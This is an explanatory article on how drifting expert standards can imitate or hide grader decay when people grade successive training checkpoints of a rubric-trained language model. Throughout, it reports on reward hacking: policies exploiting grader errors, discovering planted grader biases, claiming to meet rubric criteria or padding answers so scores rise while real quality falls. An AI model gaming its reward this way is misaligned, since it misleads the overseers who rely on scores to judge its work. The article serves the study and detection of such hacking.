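# Rater drift, anchoring and blinding when experts grade successive training checkpoints

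## Why experts are asked to grade successive checkpoints

In checkpoint validation, experts grade samples of a language model's output from successive points in its training, and the developers compare those grades with the scores of the automatic grader that supplied the training signal. If the two sets of scores diverge, the automatic grader may no longer measure what it measured at the start. The comparison works only if the experts apply the same standard throughout, and people who grade for weeks do not always do so. Researchers in educational testing call it rater drift when a rater scores work of the same quality differently at different times.

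### Training against a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scoring is easy when a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Medical advice and research plans can't be verified this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A second language model, the rubric grader, scores each answer against the rubric, and that score is the reward.

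*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that several later studies build on. For each question, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, usually from a reference answer, and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In the variant with explicit weights, these labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score, from 0 to 1, is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Pitfall criteria are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

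Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. Under a made-up rubric with four criteria and those weights, two answers might score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which signs call for urgent care (Essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Asks how old the baby is (Important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Suggests offering fluids often (Optional) | 0.3 | not met | met |
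| Avoids recommending aspirin (Pitfall) | 0.9 | met | met |
| Score | 2.9 in all | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The scores are equal, although only Answer A tells the parent when to get help.

Training then repeats the same step hundreds of times. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, the policy writes 16 answers to each question, the rubric grader scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored better than the rest of their group. At intervals during training, the developers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.

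### How a grader that agreed can stop agreeing

Developers often test a grader before they train against it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders on 40 answers from the untrained policy, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference, and chose one grader for all its experiments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Its weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority of a three-model panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Its strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

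Figures like these describe how the grader performs on answers that the policy wrote before training. Training shifts the answers towards whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. An error that affects one answer in fifty hardly matters at first. Once the policy has produced such an answer and been rewarded for it, answers with the same feature become more common, and the error can end up affecting a large share of the scores. The grader stays the same, but its average error grows because more of the answers are of the kind it misgrades. Researchers call this process reward hacking.

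Mahmoud and colleagues measured the growth by taking the criteria that the training grader credited at each checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculating the share of those credits that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The wrong credits followed a few patterns. The grader passed answers that met one half of a two-part requirement, read into an answer a claim that wasn't there, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

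Other runs reached the same result in cruder ways. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy produced answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric, and the grader could give them high scores even when the required content was missing. By step 600 of one run, 41.2% of questions had full marks for all eight of their answers, so the rubric score no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those questions.

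The fever question comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Told "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on a weighted sum of criteria replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case. The paper gives the same explanation as the table above. Criteria compensate for one another, so a policy can make up for a missed decision with extras such as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to add than a correct judgment of urgency. Over training, the policy's score on the kind of criteria it was optimised for rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the held-out physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model assigned both scores, so the result relies on physicians' criteria but not on physicians' grades.

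None of this damage shows in the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the rubric grader's score is bound to rise, because training optimises it. Developers therefore need a reference from outside the training loop, and need it more than once, because the damage can begin at different points in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known preferences in a grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked when the policy discovered them. The policy found them in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478, and had not found them in the other two by the end of the run.

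### The routine check

In its plain form the check has five steps.

1. The developers fix a set of prompts with their rubrics and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
2. Each checkpoint answers the prompts, or a sample of them.
3. The rubric grader scores the answers, and the developers take the mean for each checkpoint.
4. Qualified people grade the same answers under the same rubric, and the developers take the mean of these expert grades too.
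5. The developers subtract the experts' mean from the grader's mean and follow the difference from one checkpoint to the next.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used expert grades during training to decide whether to continue. In one procedure, they trained for 50 steps, collected 100 expert grades, and continued unless the expert score had fallen by at least one standard deviation. If it had, they collected new expert feedback and rewrote the grader's instructions. Without these repairs, the policy's quality began to fall within a few hundred steps, though the exact point varied considerably between runs. Even after they revised the grader's prompt following a round of optimisation, its agreement with the expert generally stayed below its initial level. In a scheme like this, errors in the expert grades affect both when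 training stops and what the repaired grader learns.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. True quality, *Q*, is the mean score that a checkpoint's answers would receive if someone applied the rubric correctly, by the standard that the experts held at the start of the campaign. Nobody observes *Q* directly. The grader score, *G*, is the mean that the rubric grader gives, and grader bias, *b*, is how far *G* lies above *Q*. The expert grade, averaged over the same answers, is *E*. It differs from *Q* by the experts' drift, *d*, which is zero at the start by definition, positive when the experts have become more lenient and negative when they have become harsher. Leaving aside chance variation in the sample,

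*G* = *Q* + *b*

*E* = *Q* + *d*

measured gap = *G* − *E* = *b* − *d*

True quality drops out, so the developers can monitor the grader without knowing how good the answers are. Grader bias need not start at zero, since a grader may be generous from the first day. The check is meant to detect grader decay, which is the growth of *b* during training. Wang and colleagues similarly model the grader's score as gold reward plus bias plus noise, and they call it reward hacking when the average bias grows while the gold reward stays flat or falls. Their equation covers only the grader, so it has no term like *d*. But *d* affects the routine check even if it is left out of the equation, and the gap can widen because the grader has decayed or because the experts have become harsher.

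The gap between expert and grader scores can also miss faults for a reason unrelated to drift. Experts who grade under the same rubric as the grader can expose a misapplied criterion, but their scores will not reflect a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two problems. In their medical run with the strong grader, panel models that had the rubric preferred the trained checkpoint to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Models of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, and marked the trained one down for factual errors, padding and irrelevance. A steady gap is therefore evidence only about how the grader applies the rubric.

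### How recent studies make the comparison

Few published studies use human experts for step 4 at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues call dense human grading across a whole run infeasible. Studies usually have a stronger language model do the grading instead and check its grades against a small sample graded by humans.

Wang and colleagues' own human sample is small. In their experiments the rewarded score was a "clean" grader's score plus a bonus for the planted preference, so the clean grader served as the reference for quality. To validate it, they drew 24 evaluation steps at random from different training runs, and two authors split the work equally, grading the answers under the same rubrics and guidelines as the clean grader. The mean absolute error between human and automatic scores was 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. They do not mention grading order, blinding or repeat grading for this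 validation.

The mean absolute error of 0.095 supports using the clean grader as a rough stand-in for the two authors. It is weaker evidence about change over training, because it ignores whether the grader scored too high or too low and averages early steps with late ones. A grader that scored slightly low at first and slightly high at the end could have the same error. For comparison, the study treats a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between the rewarded and clean scores as one of two signs that hacking has begun. The clean grader's errors cancel in that gap because both scores contain them, but they would not cancel in a comparison with human grades if they leaned one way late in training.

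The same researchers used a more careful procedure for a different purpose. Five authors labelled 120 answers from four runs, drawn in equal numbers from before, around and after the onset of hacking. They judged only how visible the planted shortcut was, on a three-level scale, after practising on a separate calibration set. The answers were shuffled, and the labellers could not see the training step, the reward or one another's labels. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study reports no repeat labelling by the same person. The high agreement does not show that experts would agree as closely on quality, because it is easier to judge whether a known trick is present than how good an answer is.

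Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade responses to a fixed set of 300 test prompts per field at checkpoints 25 iterations apart. They compared the panel with medical and science experts who had marked individual criteria as pass or fail, using 100 prompts and roughly 3,200 labels in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 macro-F1 against the experts, which the researchers place within the range that other studies report for agreement between human graders. F1 combines the share of a grader's "fail" verdicts that the experts agreed with and the share of the experts' "fail" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "pass", and 100 would be perfect agreement.

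There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. The weak training grader reached 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science on the same test, so by the experts' labels the reference panel is only about three to seven points better than the grader it is meant to judge. The test answers also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on other prompts and rubrics, so the researchers read the result as evidence of general competence at rubric grading. It does not show how well the panel grades the unusual answers that a policy writes late in training.

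In the rubric-free comparisons, Mahmoud and colleagues had each model judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results. They say nothing about grading order, blinding or repeat grading for the human experts' labels.

Ye and Benton report repeat grades, though their "expert" is also a language model. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same piece of creative writing several times independently, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging over 100 answers reduces such noise to about half a point, but it does not reduce a change in the expert's standard that affects every answer in a session.

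Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, come closest to addressing this. Every 20 steps, they had the training grader and a stronger reference model score the same answers to medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall. The training grader's score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. Yang and colleagues interpret the divergence as hacking. They argue that a fixed bias in the reference would shift its whole curve by a constant, so it could not make that curve fall while the other rose. In the notation above, a constant error in the reference cancels out of the change in the gap.

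The argument is sound within limits, and they acknowledge that the test cannot rule out a reference whose errors change with the policy. They looked for other evidence, such as which criteria the training grader over-credited, and it pointed towards template-like shortcuts in the answers. The worry is wider with human experts, because their errors can change over time as well as with the policy, as they tire, get used to what they read, or come to expect something of later checkpoints. A developer who sees the gap widen between the first month and the third, and wants to blame the training grader, first needs a way to show that the experts' grading has not changed.

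## How a shift in expert standards can imitate or hide grader decay

The routine check cannot provide that proof by itself, however many outputs the experts grade, because it gives two equations with three unknowns. At each checkpoint the developers measure the grader's mean *G* and the experts' mean *E*, which depend on true quality *Q*, grader bias *b* and the experts' drift *d*.

### Two measurements, three unknowns

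Take any values of *Q*, *b* and *d* that fit what the developers measured at a later checkpoint. Now pick a number *c*, lower *Q* by *c*, and raise *b* and *d* by the same amount:

*G* = (*Q* − *c*) + (*b* + *c*) = *Q* + *b*

*E* = (*Q* − *c*) + (*d* + *c*) = *Q* + *d*

Both means and the gap are unchanged. Since *c* can be any number, the same record fits a grader that has decayed badly, slightly or not at all. Statisticians call *b* "not identified" in this case.

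Two invented training campaigns, scored out of 100, illustrate the problem. In the first, true quality rises from 60 to 70 and the grader's bias stays at 2 points, but the experts become 5 points harsher. In the second, true quality stays at 60 while the policy learns to exploit the grader, whose bias rises from 2 to 8 points, and the experts become 6 points more lenient.

| | Grader's mean | Experts' mean | Measured gap | What happened | What it looks like if the experts held steady |
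|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62 → 72 | 60 → 65 | 2 → 7 | Quality up 10, no decay | Quality up 5, decay of 5 |
| Masking | 62 → 68 | 60 → 66 | 2 → 2 | No gain in quality, decay of 6 | Quality up 6, no decay |

When a shift in expert standards imitates grader decay, developers may waste money by halting a good run or rewriting a sound grader. A shift that hides decay is probably worse, because nothing in the record gives anyone a reason to look for it. Under a rule like Ye and Benton's, which lets training continue unless the expert score drops by a standard deviation, experts who become more lenient would inflate the score and could keep a run going when it should stop.

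Grader decay equals the growth in the gap plus the change in *d*, so a limit on how much *d* has changed also limits the possible decay. If the gap has widened by 5 points and the developers know that *d* has changed by no more than 5 points in either direction, decay is between 0 and 10 points. Developers have to measure the change in *d* separately, usually by having experts re-grade anchor items.

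The derivation also assumes that the grader is the same model throughout, so its bias can grow only if the outputs change. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers sometimes retire or update the models behind their services without notice. If that happens during a campaign, *b* can jump even though the policy has not exploited the grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute any gap between their training grader and their reference panel to hacking of the grader, since the two share prompts, rubrics and scoring formula. That is fair when the panel consists of fixed models. But when people grade one checkpoint in March and the next in May, a shared rubric is not enough to support that conclusion, because their standards can shift in between.

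Mahmoud and colleagues propose a third measure, which uses neither a grader nor a reference. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers to each prompt, and compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the policy to write as if it knew the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end. The calculation uses no human standard, so it cannot drift as experts do. If the measure kept improving while the expert grades fell, a developer would have some reason to suspect the experts' grading. However, the evidence for it is four runs judged against a panel of models, and it can show when quality stops rising but not how high quality is.

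In public votes on chatbots, collected outside model training, rising standards nearly cancelled out a large improvement in the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Visitors chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though, by the platform's own win records, a typical model of August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model of May 2023.

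The missing change appeared when the researchers kept only the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Controlling for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the increase only to 1.57 points. In the notation used here, *Q* had risen, *d* had fallen, and *E* had hardly moved. The voters were members of the public without a rubric, so the monthly rate can't be assumed to hold for trained experts. But the result is evidence that drift can offset more than a year of real progress.

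### The same problem in pass/fail grades

Many rubrics have only two scores, pass and fail, and developers track the percentage of outputs on which the grader and the experts agree. Suppose that, at the start, both pass 52 of 100 outputs, the grader alone passes 8, the experts alone pass 2, and both fail 38, so agreement is 90%. The table compares this starting point with three later situations.

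| | Start | Experts stricter on ten | Both looser, same ten | Both looser, different tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 52 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Grader alone passes | 8 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Experts alone pass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Both fail | 38 | 38 | 28 | 18 |
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Grader's pass rate | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Experts' pass rate | 54% | 44% | 64% | 64% |

When the experts begin to fail ten of the 52 outputs that both used to pass, agreement drops to 80% even though the grader has not changed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, falls from 0.80 to 0.61. In all ten new disagreements, the grader passes the output and the experts fail it. A generous or exploited grader produces the same pattern. Judged against their panel, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader wrongly passed 5.5% of science criteria and wrongly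 failed 2.4%, while their weak grader wrongly passed 19.8% and wrongly failed 4.4%. Their counts are of criteria and the example's are of whole outputs, but a move from 8 apparent wrong passes and 2 wrong fails to 18 and 2 would look to most developers like a good grader turning into a poor one. In a real campaign the later outputs are also new, so nobody can identify the ten on which the experts' verdict changed.

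The two right-hand columns both describe masking. In each, the grader wrongly passes ten more outputs and the experts also loosen by ten, so the difference in pass rates stays at 6 points. Agreement stays at 90% if the grader and the experts loosen on the same outputs, but falls to 70% if they loosen on different ones. Developers who plot only the mean pass rates would miss the fault in the second case, though the agreement figure reveals it. Neither measure reveals the fault in the first case, which is plausible because a feature that leads the grader to pass a bad output, such as a confident tone, could also sway a tired expert.

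A small change of standard is enough to produce these numbers. Chen and colleagues describe a voter as rejecting both answers when the better one falls below a minimum quality. An expert's pass mark works in the same way. Suppose the experts' impressions of the outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 54% are above the pass mark. Raising the mark by 2.5 points cuts the pass rate to 44%. If 90% of the outputs had been passing, the same rise would have cut the rate to about 85%. So even a constant change in severity gives a different *d* at different checkpoints, depending on how many outputs are near the pass mark.

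Chen and colleagues also note that a voter can become harder to please either because the minimum rises or because the voter reads more closely and notices more flaws in the same answer. Both changes lower *d*, and they can't be distinguished from votes alone. The difference matters a good deal for experts, because someone who has learned to spot real errors has drifted, by the definition used here, but has also become a better judge.

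### Four kinds of drift

The discussion so far assumes that the experts' scores shift by the same amount on every output. Other kinds of shift can affect means and correlations differently. Correlation here measures how closely the grader's scores and the experts' scores rise and fall together across outputs, with 1 meaning a perfect straight-line relationship. Developers can calculate it within a single checkpoint or across the pooled outputs of all checkpoints.

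This example uses two checkpoints with equal numbers of outputs. Quality rises from 60 to 70, and the grader's bias stays at 2. At each checkpoint, the expert and grader scores both have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.80. The table shows the result when the experts change in one way before they grade the later checkpoint.

| Change in the experts | Measured gap at the later checkpoint | Correlation within that checkpoint | Correlation pooled over both |
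|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 5 points harsher on every output | 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grades only half as far from 60 as before | 7 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A 20-point criterion refused to a quarter of outputs | 7 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Random error with a standard deviation of 10 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

In the row for harsher experts, subtracting 5 from every expert grade does not change the correlation within the checkpoint. Pooling the checkpoints also brings in the movement between them. For two groups of equal size, this adds a quarter of the product of the two changes in mean to the covariance, and a quarter of each squared change to the corresponding variance. The grader's mean rose by 10 and the experts' by 5, so the covariance is 80 + 12.5, the variances are 125 and 106.25, and the correlation is 0.80. It would have been 0.84 if the experts had not become harsher.

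That small fall might pass as a faint warning, but in the masking campaign the pooled correlation rises instead. The grader's mean goes up by 6 points with no gain in quality. The pooled correlation would be 0.77 if the experts held steady, but it is 0.82 when they also drift upwards by 6 points. Any two sets of scores that rise together correlate better when pooled, whether or not quality has improved. The pooled figure is therefore the worst of the three to rely on for this purpose, though it is tempting because it uses all the data.

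In a labelling exercise in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages from research papers that they found annoying. One annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other marked 5.6% of the 2026 passages in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. This jump may reflect a uniform shift in the annotator's standards, but a difference in the passages could also explain it. Because the study mixed its groups of passages in random order, a change of mood would have affected every group alike and left comparisons between them mostly intact. A campaign that grades each checkpoint in its own session lacks this protection, because any change in the grader between sessions coincides with a change of checkpoint.

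Experts can also start to use the scale differently, for instance by avoiding high and low marks. In the example, they now grade half as far from 60 as they used to, so an output that once earned 80 gets 70 and one that earned 40 gets 50. The gap would not have changed if quality had stayed at 60. It widens because the model improved, and it would keep widening with further improvement. Such drift is easy to mistake for decay, since reward hacking also grows as training goes on. The drift can be detected from the spread of the expert grades, because their standard deviation at the later checkpoint has halved. If the compression is exactly linear, the correlation between grader and expert grades within the checkpoint doesn't change, though experts who avoid only the extremes would lower it somewhat.

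A change on a single criterion is harder to detect. Suppose every output used to earn 20 points for some requirement, and the experts now deny those points to a quarter of the outputs, good and poor alike. The mean expert score falls by the same 5 points as under a uniform shift, but the correlation between expert and grader scores within the checkpoint drops to 0.60, because the grader still awards the points. Comparing scores on each criterion shows where the disagreement is, but not whether the experts' standard changed. Mahmoud and colleagues traced about a third of their graders' wrong passes to partly met criteria. If experts used to accept half of a requirement and begin to demand all of it, the data will look the same as when a policy learns to supply only half and the grader passes it.

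Random noise in an expert's grades leaves the mean unchanged, at least on an open scale, but distorts other statistics. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each sorted 200 images with known answers into categories. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. One annotator improved over the first trials, was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. That annotator was one of three chosen because their accuracy drifted in distinct ways, so the case shows that such changes can happen but not how common they are. On pass/fail grades, noise does shift the mean. If an expert reverses one verdict in ten at random, a true pass rate of 50% stays at 50%, but a true rate of 80% appears as 74%. As the model improves from 50% to 80%, the gap between grader and expert therefore widens by 6 points, although neither has become more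 lenient or severe.

Noise can also hide a real difference. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, largely on annotators' choices between two replies. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. When tested against the choice of one annotator drawn at random, a reward model trained on the unanimous choices was right 59.02% of the time, and the untrained model 59.01%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 70.86% and 66.84%. Part of the contrast arises because unanimous pairs are easier, but a team with one label per pair would have concluded that training had no effect.

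A developer cannot tell from these traces whether the experts' standards have shifted or the grader has decayed. Correlation is symmetric in the two sets of scores. If the policy finds a trick that earns 5 undeserved points on every output, the gap and the correlation within the checkpoint are the same as if the experts had become uniformly harsher. If the trick earns 20 points on a quarter of the outputs, they are the same as if the experts had become stricter on one criterion. Neither a stable correlation nor a falling one proves whether the grader is sound. At best, the pattern suggests what kind of change to look for.

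### Two production records

Meta has published batch-by-batch figures, with explanations, from two large annotation programmes. Both programmes collected preferences, in which annotators choose between two outputs, and trained a reward model on them. Neither used expert grades under a rubric, but the same question arises of whether the outputs or the annotators changed between batches.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Over the weeks, strong preferences became rarer and near-ties much more common. The paper attributes this to the models, saying that as both answers improved, choosing between two equally good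 ones became harder.

This account is reasonable, and some of their other results fit it. For example, when three raters compared finished models with competitors, they agreed less where the two models had similar win rates. But several other things changed in the same weeks. The team added annotators, and the existing ones grew familiar with the work. It asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Any of these changes could make annotators less willing to call one answer significantly better, and a newcomer may use the four labels differently from someone who has used them for three months.

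Touvron and colleagues screened annotators with four tests, one of which required candidates to match the team's own preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. These tests make newcomers resemble the team on the day they start, but don't affect how anyone's standard shifts afterwards. Reviewers also checked annotations for consistency with the dialogue, instruction following, grammar and safety, none of which concerns the strength of a preference. The team sampled from both the new and the previous model in each round, which gives a fair comparison between those two models that week but doesn't keep the meaning of "significantly better" the same from week 1 to week 14.

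The published record neither shows nor excludes a change in the annotators. Such a change is a serious possibility, because the share of Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 points a month on pairs of unchanged models. People who first voted later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month of later arrival, so continued recruiting could also shift a programme's standards. The comparison is loose, because Arena voters could reject both answers and Meta's annotators had to choose. The two explanations predict different results if annotators in a late week re-judge pairs from an early one, but there is no mention of such a test in the account of the batches.

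The chat-character results need explaining because they show no apparent decay. Nie and colleagues divided their preference data into four batches, dated from September to December 2024, and for each date trained a reward model on all the data up to then. The table gives the accuracy of the earliest and latest models at predicting annotators' choices in each batch. In the static data, annotators judged replies in finished conversations; in the interactive data, they chatted with the character themselves.

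| | 23 Sept. | 18 Oct. | 18 Nov. | 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, model of September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| Static, model of December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| Interactive, model of September | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Interactive, model of December | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

The December model learned the later batches without losing accuracy on the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to annotation guidelines that were deliberately kept nearly unchanged, so that labels from different periods stayed aligned. The figures rule out that December's annotators reversed September's preferences on similar replies, because no single model could have fitted both sets of labels, and accuracy on one batch would have suffered.

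The reward model accuracy figures don't rule out enough changes in annotators' standards to support the explanation. A choice between two replies doesn't reveal a uniform shift, because an annotator who has become 5 points harsher on both still prefers the same one. The replies also changed from version to version, so a reward model could learn one standard for the older style and another for the newer without the conflict lowering its accuracy. The September model did badly on all later data, and no better than a coin toss on the interactive data. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the conversations and the difficulty of the interactive task, but a change in the annotators would also have lowered its accuracy.

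The guidelines also changed somewhat, as questions for annotators evolved with new features and newly observed failures, although two core questions, on needless refusals and repetitive stock replies, stayed throughout. After version 12 overused emojis, the team deliberately shifted the standard on that criterion by adjusting the guidelines for versions 13 to 15. Nie and colleagues may be right that careful guidelines kept the batches compatible. Testing this would require December's annotators to judge some of September's pairs, and their account of the four batches includes no such test.

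## Fatigue and changing severity over a long grading campaign

A batch record like Meta's can't show whether its annotators' grading changed. Researchers in other fields have looked for such changes more directly, by giving medical examiners, essay markers, radiologists and people who label images or tweets the same work at different times, or by checking their answers against known ones. None of these researchers had experts grade a model's checkpoints under a rubric.

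Over an hour or a day, raters tire, speed up, fall into habits and lose concentration. Over weeks, they get better at the task and may relax or tighten their standards. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) distinguishes several patterns, including practice, fatigue, and a growing tendency to favour or avoid the ends of the scale. For the routine check, the difference between error and severity matters most, because random mistakes mostly average out of the gap but a change in severity does not.

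### Harsher or more lenient by the end of a session

Clinical examinations resemble a grading queue, because medical students move through a series of stations while the examiner at each one scores student after student on the same task. Three studies looked for a trend in such scores, with differing results. McLaughlin and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88% with each station of a ten-station practice exam, so a doctor in training scored 8.8% higher at a station taken last than at one taken first. Hope and Cameron found a decline in an undergraduate exam, where the last group of students scored 3.27% below the first. In an Ontario exam for nurses trained abroad, scores showed no general trend, though late candidates did worse at one of the twelve stations. None of these studies could separate changes in the examiners from changes in the candidates, who may improve as they move from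 station to station.

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, avoided this problem by using recordings. In a third-year exam at Keele University, examiners scored videos of student performances between live students. Each video came early in the queue for some examiners and late for others, so a difference between its early and late scores could not come from the student. Thirty-eight examiners gave 157 scores on a scale from 6 to 27. After adjustment for the performance and the examiner, the mean was 19.9 for videos in the first eight places and 18.6 for later ones. The difference of 1.3 points is 6.2% of the scale's range, or 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, which is unrelated to the drift *d*). Nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a shift of that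 size to change the result.

On a rubric scored from 0 to 1, a shift like the examiners', 6.2% of the range, would be about 0.06. Wang and colleagues treat a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between two automatic scores as a sign of reward hacking, so the shift would equal half to three-quarters of such a gap. No one has tested whether experts who grade model outputs shift by a similar amount.

Yeates and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is also tentative. When they analysed every score from the exam, live and recorded, scores fell by 0.06 points with each later place in the queue, and the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). This comes to about half a point over the eight or so places between the middle of the early half and the middle of the late half, so the two analyses agree on the direction but not on the size. Examiners also knew when they were watching a video, although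 the researchers doubt that this would affect late videos more than early ones.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for drift, but it could raise or lower scores. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute rising scores to fatigue, while Yeates and colleagues offer it as a possible cause of falling ones. They also suggest that examiners hesitate to give low marks while they are unsure of the standard and gain confidence as they see more students. Some examiners may drift up while others drift down, which would barely change the average. Developers therefore can't correct for fatigue with a standard adjustment. But if experts grade a session's outputs in training order, a trend in either direction distorts the newest checkpoint's grades most.

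### Lapses in accuracy

Raters can also become less accurate without changing their standard. The clearest records of individual raters come from CIFAR-10H, a public set of human labels for small photographs whose correct labels are known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compares each crowd worker's accuracy in the first and second halves of a 200-image session. Of 2,571 workers, 18 lost more than 10 percentage points. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the drops.

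Accuracy fell in different ways. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then returned to the initial level. Each session contained ten attention checks, and annotator 1004 passed nine of them, so a few checks spread over a session can evidently miss a lapse of twenty images. Half of the 18 annotators passed enough checks to meet the dataset's 75% threshold.

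Collapses this large were rare, affecting 0.7% of workers, though that figure leaves out smaller declines. Sorting photographs into ten categories is much easier than judging a long medical answer against a rubric, and choosing the wrong category is neither lenient nor severe. A tired expert's mistakes on a pass/fail criterion may well lean one way, for example toward leniency if the expert skims an answer and misses an omission.

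The same paper cites two studies of radiologists, who make harder judgments. In a workshop where 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Without the matching rate of missed cancers, we can't tell whether the additional false alarms came from readers growing stricter or less accurate. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions became less alike as the day went on, but more alike again around midday, and this recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity between reports is not the same as accuracy, but any such pattern would affect the comparison if a team graded one checkpoint on Monday morning and the next on Friday afternoon.

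### Repeated labels and falling agreement over ten weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three native-speaking students labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round of 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

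The researchers looked for "autopilot", in which an annotator repeats a label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and the increase was consistent for two of the three annotators. Those two also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on. Kappa fell most steeply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64.

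Some of these runs would occur by chance. If tweets come in random order and the labels have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the mean run is about 1/(1 − Σ*p*²). The finished dataset is roughly 41% negative, 42% neutral and 15% positive, which gives a mean run of 1.56. The early runs were slightly shorter than this, and the late ones were longer. A late batch with more tweets of one kind would lengthen the runs even if the annotators paid full attention.

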